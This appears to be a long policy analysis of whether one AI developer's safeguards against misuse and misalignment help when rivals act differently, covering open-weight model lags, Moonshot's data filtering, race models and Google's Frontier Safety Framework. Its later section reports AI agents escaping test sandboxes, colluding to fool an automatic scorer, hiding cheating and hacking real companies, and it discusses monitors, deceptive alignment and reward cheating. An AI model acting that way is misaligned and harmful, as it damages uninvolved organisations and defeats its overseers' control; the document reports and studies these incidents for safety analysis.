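The trial is also out of date, because anyone can now download models that score higher on general tests than any model available to the public in mid-2025. It also tested only novices, and a trained biologist missing one piece of knowledge might gain more from a model's help. Shah and colleagues expect AI to increase the number of people able to cause severe harm. The trial shows that this had not measurably happened with the models and tasks it covered.

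One company's safeguards can also do more than block requests. According to Shah and colleagues, societies prevent deliberate mass harm partly by stopping attacks and partly by deterring them, for example with the threat of prison. A developer that monitors its users may notice someone planning an attack before they switch to another model, and could alert the authorities. Attackers who know this might avoid protected models from the start, leaving the monitoring to catch only careless people. But some attackers are careless, and the worked example leaves out this benefit of monitoring.

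When Filan asked about AI systems that get dangerous help from other AI systems, Albanie mentioned a case in which harm builds up piecemeal across several developers, none of which sees enough to recognise it. He said that Google DeepMind's approach does not explicitly handle this. Even if every company had safeguards, the companies would also need some way to compare what they see to catch such harm.

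### How far behind the alternatives are

Open-weight models are the clearest alternative for an attacker, because anyone can download one and its developer cannot take it back. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones vary with the method used.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. Kimi then scored 337, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Several other flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release, with lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for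 DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. That is similar to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models lag further behind on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models were four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions are secret. A developer can train its model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how useful a model would be for something new.

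None of these figures measures dangerous capabilities directly. A model could be close to the frontier in general but much further behind in biology, for example if its developer had removed the relevant training data. There is more direct evidence that strong hacking capabilities have spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues had treated AI's discovery of at least one new vulnerability in real software as an early warning sign.

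The first premise therefore looks sound for hacking, though open models lag the best closed ones by months. It is less certain for biological weapons.

### What a lead is worth

This delay matters because the first worked example assumes that all three developers already have the capability. At first, only one of them will.

Suppose an unprotected dangerous model creates 1 unit of risk a month and a protected one creates 0.1. With no safeguards, the total over 24 months is 24 units. Now suppose the leading developer protects its model, and the first rival to match it releases an unprotected model 6 months later. The first 6 months add 0.6 units and the remaining 18 months add 18, for a total of 18.6. If every developer had adopted safeguards, the total would have been 2.4.

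In general, a lead of L months gives a total of 24 − 0.9L. Full adoption has the same effect as a lead that never ends. The leading developer's safeguards provide protection for as long as its lead lasts and contribute almost nothing afterward.

How much a real lead would reduce the total depends on which measured lag is the best guide. A three-month lead, about the lag Raschka found in December 2026, would reduce it only to 21.3. A four-month lead, Epoch AI's average lag, would reduce it to 20.4, and a nine-month lead, the middle of the range on private tests, would reduce it to 15.9.

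Keeping the model from the public would not do much better. In the six-month example, attackers would have no dangerous model until the rival's release, and the total would be 18 instead of 18.6. The same limit applies to anything a developer does only to its own model, unless that also slows down rivals, so the limit does not come from any weakness in Google DeepMind's safeguards.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it covers only one dangerous capability. New capabilities keep arriving, and the leader gets a new lead with each one. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", since the best closed models keep becoming useful for more valuable tasks. If the closed developers all protect their models, attackers who rely on open ones will always be some months behind, and defenders can use the best models in the meantime. The delay helps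 if defenders can prepare for each new capability within those months, for instance by hardening likely targets, but it helps much less if they need years.

A lead can also help the developer. Filan suggested that whoever has the smartest AI first might use it to look for new dangers before anyone else finds them, and Albanie agreed this was an advantage. This helps only if the developer searches for those dangers and tells the people who can fix them.

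### What happened when Moonshot removed cyberattack material

A developer of open-weight models cannot monitor or cut off people who run their own copies, but it can try to make the model less capable of harm before releasing it. Shah and colleagues call this capability suppression. In 2025 they had no reliable method for it, and they worried that it might damage too many legitimate uses.

Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. In Moonshot's in-house test of how well models exploit flaws in real software, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

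The safeguard doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. The score would have risen by about 57 percentage points without the safeguard, which removed fewer than 10 of those points. This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more training on coding and other practical tasks. On one test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A company that wants scores like these may be unable to avoid teaching its model most of what a hacker needs.

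Moonshot also tested V4.1-Flash, an open model from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek, which solved 85.7% of the tasks. An attacker who wanted the open model with the highest score on this test could use DeepSeek's instead. Filtering lowered Kimi's score by 9.5 percentage points, but it lowered the best score available to such an attacker by only 4.8 points, from the 90.5% an unfiltered Kimi would have scored to 85.7%. Even cutting Kimi's score to zero would not have lowered that best score further.

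Moonshot seems to have understood this. It said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. That aim concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what other models already make possible. Moonshot met that standard, because its released model scored below DeepSeek's. But if every company only avoids adding risk, the existing risk will never fall. If DeepSeek and Moonshot each used the other's model as the baseline, neither would have a reason to reduce risk below it.

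The case also complicates the second premise, which divides developers into those that protect their models and those that do not. Moonshot made some effort to limit misuse and still released a model that is very good at exploiting software. An attacker cares about how much help a model gives despite its developer's efforts.

### The assumption that development is centralised

The misuse strategy assumes that dangerous capabilities arise in centrally developed frontier models. If only a few companies can build such models, they can control access to them. Industry-wide adoption of safeguards would also seem achievable, because a handful of companies can agree more easily than thousands of people.

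The assumption deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because it covers who develops models but not who can run them afterwards. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the assumption in that one company developed it, at a scale few others could match. But its weights are open, and since 4 November anyone with enough hardware has been able to run a copy. Blocking access requires centralised deployment as well as centralised development.

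Publishing weights is also irreversible. Albanie told Filan that if someone discovered a serious danger in an open model, nobody could shut down access to it. He added that society might still judge openness to be worth the risk, and there are good reasons why it might. Interconnects notes that the cost of a task falls enormously once an openly licensed model can do it. Defenders can use cheap models too. Still, each release of a more capable open model permanently reduces what later safeguards can achieve. A plan that works only while dangerous models stay on a few companies' servers has to account for decisions to release such models, including decisions by companies that don't follow the plan.

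Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the assumption. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original cost, and it comes without the original developer's monitoring or access limits. Security for model weights, which the paper discusses at length, does not prevent this, because distillation requires only ordinary use of the stronger model, not access to its weights.

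People disagree about how much the leading Chinese models owe to distillation. The Chinese commentator She Zongming describes the argument in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), a piece on whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has saved face for Chinese AI. US companies have long accused their Chinese rivals of distilling their models. In the months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, three US security agencies intervened, Anthropic made further accusations and strengthened its defences, and OpenAI published its first report on countering distillation. Few notable Chinese models came out in those months, and some people took this as proof that Chinese companies could not make progress without copying.

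Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy and credits the model's improvement to original changes in its architecture. She Zongming argues that distillation can help a company catch up but cannot put it in the lead. In She's view, K3.1 Pro is the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation, because it improved despite the new defences.

The release is weaker evidence than that, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and would have kept anything K3 had learned from other companies' models before the defences were introduced. The defences may also have been incomplete. Still, Moonshot's explanation is plausible, since the company used much more computing power for the additional training, which alone could have produced large gains.

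How much Google DeepMind can do alone depends on how Moonshot caught up. If distillation explains much of the short lag, a developer could lengthen its lead by detecting and blocking people who collect its models' outputs for training. It could also delay the release of its most dangerous models, since nobody can distil a model they cannot use. Each extra month of lead would be worth 0.9 units in the worked example. If rivals are catching up mainly through their own research and computing power, these measures would gain very little time.

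## Misalignment: a careful developer does not make a careless one safe

A person who wants to misuse AI can take a refused request to another company. A developer's safeguards against misalignment cannot be bypassed this way, because the danger comes from the model itself. If Google trains Gemini to pursue the goals Google intended, or stops it in time when it pursues others, Gemini will not cause severe harm through misalignment, whatever OpenAI or Moonshot does with its own models. Shah and colleagues treat alignment as a property of a single system, and Google can in principle carry out their whole strategy on its own computers.

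But other developers' models will still exist, and one of them may be misaligned.

### How the risks add up

Suppose that three developers each have a 10% chance of building a misaligned model that causes a catastrophe, and that careful alignment work would cut this to 1%. These numbers are invented. If the three chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how many developers do the work:

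| Developers that do the alignment work | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| One | 20% |
| Two | 12% |
| All three | 3% |

Each developer's alignment work lowers the total risk of catastrophe by seven to nine percentage points, even if the others do nothing. In the misuse example, the first two developers' safeguards made no difference when attackers looked for the least protected model. Google therefore has a better reason to act alone on alignment than on misuse. Yet even a perfectly safe Gemini would leave a 19% chance of a catastrophe from the other two developers.

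Many of the people harmed would never have used the careless developer's model, which makes the harm what economists call an externality. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives older examples from competition between countries. Infectious pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and criminals stole cyberweapons developed by the US government and used them around the world. A country's own precautions did not protect its citizens from leaks elsewhere. Similarly, Google can monitor its own models and limit what they can access, but it cannot switch off another developer's models.

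### Publishing a method does not put it into use

Google can still help other developers make their models safer. If it publishes an alignment method that works, its rivals can read it the same day, so the knowledge is close to a best-shot good. But using the method takes computing power and staff time, and may make the model worse at something else.

Shah and colleagues discuss some of these trade-offs as "safer design patterns", design choices that make a system safer but sacrifice something else its developer wants. For example, a system could check with its user before taking any important action that it cannot undo, but this would make it slower to use than a rival that acts without asking. A developer could also limit how freely a model experiments during training, which makes it less likely to discover ways of cheating for reward, but also less likely to find a creative solution. Google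 DeepMind wants to measure such trade-offs and find designs that lose less performance for the same amount of safety.

Monitoring costs money for as long as a model is in use. To reduce this cost, Shah and colleagues propose having a cheap monitor read everything and pass only the suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable, expensive one.

When a monitor catches a model misbehaving during training, a developer may also have to forgo the obvious response, which is to penalise whatever the monitor flags. The 2025 paper warns that such penalties could teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. A developer that ignored the warning would see fewer alerts and might think its model had improved.

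Google DeepMind focuses on methods that fit the way developers already train AI, which should keep some of these costs down and so make the methods easier for rivals to adopt.

Publishing could build the consensus Google DeepMind hopes for if developers neglect safety because they don't know what good practice is, or disagree about it. But developers who neglect safety because a rival is close behind could agree with the whole paper and still not change what they do.

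### A mathematical model of the race

The paper's warning about race dynamics cites a model by three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which appeared in a journal in 2016. In the original report, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, define the race as follows:

- There are n teams trying to build the first true AI.
- Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
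- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e, from 0 to 1, is the enmity between teams.

If µ is large, the race depends mostly on ability, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If µ is small, skimping can decide the race.

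In a race between two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, each team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, because its AI works 90% of the time, so it gains about 0.009. The lower safety matters only in the half of cases where that team wins, so it loses 0.005. Each team therefore has an incentive to lower its safety.

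This continues until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are both 0.005. Neither team can then do better by changing its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of a disaster at this point is 50%.

In general, a small cut in safety of size ε brings a gain of εse/µ and a loss of ε/n. Setting the two equal gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if that is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), so it rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

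Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

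More teams make a disaster more likely in all of these cases. The model has one exception, which occurs when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams then reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

Information also makes the race more dangerous, which is the more surprising result. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to make up for it, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. In 2013 the three researchers thought that AI developers were nearly ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today each developer can compare its released models with its rivals' on public tests, which is closer to the case where every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

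Armstrong and colleagues do not calculate what one team could achieve by refusing to cut corners, but their definitions are enough to work it out. Return to the first case, with two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and no information, and suppose that the first team publicly commits to total safety. The result depends on what the second team does:

- If it stays at 0.5, it wins 87.5% of the time, and the chance of a disaster falls from 50% to 44%.
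- If it chooses the level that is now best for itself, it raises its safety to about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut so much to win. The chance of a disaster falls to 12%.
- If it takes no precautions at all, it always wins, and disaster is certain. It would have been 94% likely if the first team had stayed at 0.5.

Shah and colleagues describe something like the last case when they write that if an incautious developer "races ahead with no regard to safety", restraint by others "may not accomplish very much". The model gives the same result for that kind of rival. But if the rival weighs its own risks, one team's restraint accomplishes a great deal, and the careful team's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33.

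But the commitment works only if the second team believes it. Once the second team has become more careful, the first could do better still by quietly cutting its own safety to about 0.7. Real developers do go back on such promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

### The danger of talking about a race

The model treats enmity as fixed, but what people say about a race may affect how much they fear losing it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, consider the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. They accept that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its aim to lead the world in AI. They also look for ways to describe AI development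 that would encourage countries and companies to cooperate.

Chatham House (2023), a British foreign policy institute, similarly argued that governments that see AI as a race might set ethical rules aside when an advantage seems urgent enough, or treat them only as a way to get ahead.

Calling the situation a race may also be inaccurate. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a purely self-interested developer, because the first to build powerful AI gains nothing if that AI is likely to be misaligned.

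None of these arguments measures how much rhetoric changes what developers do. In the table, halving the enmity between two uninformed teams removes the danger entirely, which suggests how much rhetoric could matter. Google DeepMind adds a little to the talk of a race in its paper, but it uses the idea to argue for common standards, while others use it to argue for speed.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

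Newer models deal with how fast developers go. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, imagines three labs in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which makes every later AI model less dangerous. A catastrophe, which Gan takes to mean misalignment, destroys the value of all three labs no matter which one causes it.

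When the labs race, each uses 50% of its computing power on capabilities, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that serves the labs' joint interest, each would use only 0.06%, the period would last 69 months, and the chance would be 6%. If only one lab limits itself to 0.06%, the other two reduce their share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls to 57%.

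Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because it brings only 27% of the reduction a common rule would. But 27% is not far short of a proportional share for one lab out of three. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be a very large achievement for a single company.

The model also shows why the labs do not slow down on their own. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, where a hazard of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this threshold. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from competition for a commercial prize that is easier to win by arriving early. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the delay if it lowered the hazard by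 at least 0.0025.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. How rivals respond to restraint depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a lab's value. If the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

In the same model, faster racing between labs limits what Google DeepMind can achieve by sharing its research. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, so the chance would fall only to 66%. In the cases Gan tried with more productive research, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Most of the benefit remains, so the research is still well worth publishing.

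### A leader with time to spare

A developer that is ahead can slow down without immediately losing its lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research progresses. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. Since only the leader's capability affects the risk, the leader can reduce that risk by itself.

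In what the two economists call the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause.

Whether self-interested firms would do this depends mainly on how dangerous AI is. If the risk is low, they always race. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research also favours pacing, presumably because it shortens the pause needed for safety to catch up. This result is more hopeful for Google DeepMind than Gan's, in which better safety research makes labs speed up.

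A leading developer can pause only while its lead lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a leader who stopped completely would lose its advantage in roughly a year. Google may have less time, because it is not clearly ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI.

A leader can also slow down too much. In a companion model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the leading country's labs slow down together while a rival country keeps racing. Their safest choice is to spend 2.5% of their computing power on capabilities, which gives a 57% chance of a global catastrophe. Their own AI accounts for 24 percentage points of that and the rival's for 33. If they slow further, to 0.85%, which is just enough to stay ahead, the chance rises to 72% because the world is exposed to the rival's AI for longer, even though their own becomes safer.

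Some experimental evidence suggests that being ahead makes people more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised players' risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often.

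This evidence is weak. The effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another, and the researchers found it only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. The game also left out the harm to outsiders that makes misalignment a shared problem, because the setback affected only the player who took the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is dangerous for developers to know how far their rivals have got, because in their model each team chooses its safety level once and uses that information to decide how much to skimp. Fudenberg and Koh conclude the opposite, because the firms in their model watch each other and can respond. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating on a pause more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to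 how AI companies behave, since they adjust to one another continually and keep their best AI systems private for a while.

### Whether caution attracts customers or imitators

Caution might also be profitable. Customers dislike an AI system that invents facts or deletes the wrong files, so a developer has reason to fix the failures that customers can see. Neither economic model includes this incentive. In Gan's model, the prize depends on arriving early, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm's profits depend on its own capability and its rival's. If customers did reward safety, racing would be less attractive than either model implies.

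But customers would have trouble noticing deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. A developer that skipped the expensive checks for it could sell what looked like the same product for less. The commercial incentive to prevent misalignment is therefore weakest for the form that most worries Shah and colleagues.

A careful developer might also set an example, though a careless one might too. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, and players were more likely to switch to Safe after the opponent had played Safe. The researchers had not planned to test this either, but the finding was more robust than the effect of being ahead.

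AI companies have so far followed one another mainly in what they say. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Anthropic favours a "coordinated" and "verifiable" approach, which means it would want others to slow down too.

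Finally, a rival might slow down for its own sake if it came to believe that racing was too dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the harm from losing control exceeds the benefit of winning, pausing can be in a country's own interest. Fudenberg and Koh's result for high risk is similar. If these models are right, a developer may change its rivals' behaviour more by producing convincing evidence of misalignment than by quietly holding back. Several developers unintentionally produced such evidence in 2026.

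### AI agents that broke into real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later found that the damage had spread further than it first reported. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), the agents had also entered customers' environments on other companies' AI infrastructure services.

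Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, helped one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They made some effort to hide their cheating from the scorer, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigation covered one week and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards.

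After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude took login details from a company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it obtained to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the third, the model stopped when it realised its target was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

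At first, Anthropic mainly blamed the test environment. An outside testing company, Irregular, had accidentally left it connected to the internet, while the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation. Under that explanation, the incidents were close to what Shah and colleagues call mistakes, because the model did not know it was harming anyone.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It had found a fourth incident, and a closer study showed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. Researchers reran parts of the test from the malicious software incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged that real harm was more likely but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this as misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness.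 In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

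Meta's case became public the same month. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's because both began with a configuration error. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Meta blamed Irregular for accidentally giving the model internet access. The company told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

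Willison notes that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. Google DeepMind's second line of defence depends on limiting what a model can access, and a year after publishing the plan, Google had not managed to do this reliably with its own model. According to the report that Willison quotes, Irregular was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These cases show the same weakness, so securing its own systems without help is harder for a developer in practice than in principle. Because Irregular was involved in all four cases, the developers' failures were not independent, contrary to the assumption in the worked example.

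In each case, the harm reached organisations that had not agreed to take part in the test. Hugging Face could not have prevented the attack by aligning its own models, because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Axios that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

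The incidents fell far short of severe harm and are poor evidence of deliberate takeover. Anthropic found no sign that its models coordinated with one another, tried to evade oversight or pursued any goal beyond their assigned task. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, on a large scale and without permission, but mostly to get a better score. The developers had also instructed the models to hack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic had turned off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it believes one of those safeguards would have blocked the three main attacks.

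Even an agent that does not seek power can harm outsiders if it puts its task ahead of their safety. More capable agents could do much more damage in the same way.

The disclosures are also a case of one developer following another's example. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later, and Anthropic then urged other developers to check their own records. But a developer gives up much less by admitting to an incident than by delaying a model, so this is only weak evidence that rivals would follow a developer that slowed down.

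## How Google's own release rules take other developers into account

Google applies the paper's misuse strategy through its Frontier Safety Framework. The strategy depends on other developers because attackers can switch models, and the framework's test for releasing a model takes this dependence into account.

Many of the same people worked on both documents. Rohin Shah helped develop version 2.0 of the framework, which came out two months before the paper, and Allan Dafoe and Anca Dragan helped lead the work. In the current version, Google refers readers to the paper for details of its safeguards against misuse and misalignment.

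Google published the first version in May 2024 and the fourth, version 3.1, in April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) used a category of risk threshold that version 3.1 had introduced.

### Critical capability levels

The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) are five "critical capability levels". A model reaches one when, without safeguards, it might create a heightened risk of severe harm. Three concern misuse: the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, to help with cyberattacks, and to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the first if it has substantially sped up AI progress, and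 the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

Version 3.1 also added two lower "tracked" levels. One covers weapons attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. The other covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control.

For each critical level, Google recommends how well a developer should protect the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND on which higher security levels stop more capable thieves. For the three misuse levels, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which Google added to the scale. This level is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a government. Google recommends Level 3 for models that speed up AI research and Level 4 for those that automate it.

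### How the wording changed

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether "organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a post published the same day, called the security of model weights a "collective-action problem" because one company's efforts are worth much less if others do not match them.

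Google did not specify which protocols depended on other companies, which companies had to join, or what it would do if they refused. A conditional promise can give rivals a reason to do their part, but without these details they had little to respond to, and Google remained free to decide later.

Google dropped the clause in version 3.0, seven months later, and has not brought it back. It kept the claim that its safeguards would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a leading developer's safeguards reduce risk while its lead lasts. In the sentence just before, Google says more accurately that the value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced" without broad adoption.

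Removing the clause made Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) look more like a firm commitment, but the same version was the first to list other developers' models among the things Google could consider when approving a release.

| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's adoption may depend on others | Yes | No | No |
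| Full protection requires others to adopt similar safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals' models can count in approving a release despite misuse risk | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Example of when Google might relax security | Similar models have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | Similar models have weaker security | Similar models have weaker security |
| Recommended security for misuse levels | 2 | 2 | 2+ |

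In version 2.0, Google's example of a reason to relax security was that similar models were widely available and had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. That is at least some evidence that the capability is less dangerous than Google had feared. Since version 3.0, the example has been that similar public models have weaker security. Under this wording, a rival's weak security can be a reason for Google to relax its own, even if nobody knows whether the capability is safe.

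Version 3.1 also made some rules stricter. It raised the recommended security for all three misuse levels. Version 3.0 had listed Google's conditions for accepting a risk after the words "if, for example", which left room for other grounds, and Google shortened this to "if" in version 3.1.

### The test in version 3.1

Before Google releases a new frontier model to the public, it assesses the risk of misuse in roughly these steps:

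1. Google tests how close the model is to each critical or tracked level. It gives the model tools and extra computing power, so that the results reflect what users could get out of it.
2. If the model reaches none of the levels, Google considers the risk acceptable.
3. If the model reaches a misuse level, Google develops safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks. It then tests them and estimates the risk that remains.
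4. Google decides whether that remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what other public models can do and how well protected they are.
5. Google checks the security of the weights. It can accept the recommended level, or a lower one that it judges adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.
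6. If the model has reached a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case. An internal body reviews the assessment, and Google releases the model only if that body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

Google considers rivals' models in the fourth and fifth steps. It explains that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

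A rival's release can make the danger of Google's model more acceptable, but it does not affect the first step, in which Google decides whether the model has reached a critical level. Google measures how much a model helps an attacker compared with a world that has no generative AI, so a model can reach a critical level even if several equally dangerous ones are already public. This is an improvement on version 2.0, where Google compared a model's help with major cyberattacks to the help available from the AI tools of 2024.

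The test for models that reach the AI research levels is stricter in that Google does not list rivals' models among the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and looks instead at the model's own tendencies. This makes sense for misalignment, because a misaligned model at Google adds to the danger even if another company already has one. A misaligned model can also do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, so Google DeepMind (2025) announced alongside version 3.0 that it would extend safety case reviews to large internal uses of models with advanced AI research abilities.

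But Google can judge the security of these models adequate because it matches that of similar ones. Level 4 security is the strongest protection Google recommends and the one it ties most explicitly to other companies. It says the whole frontier AI field must adopt this level for models that automate AI research. Google warns that unrestricted access to such a model could be catastrophic without an effective defence.

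Google has probably not yet had to apply this part of the framework in full. In its October report on Argon, Google found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose a Google model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, and Google will accept releasing it if the release raises the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack by no more than one percentage point. The numbers here are invented, and Google has published no such limit.

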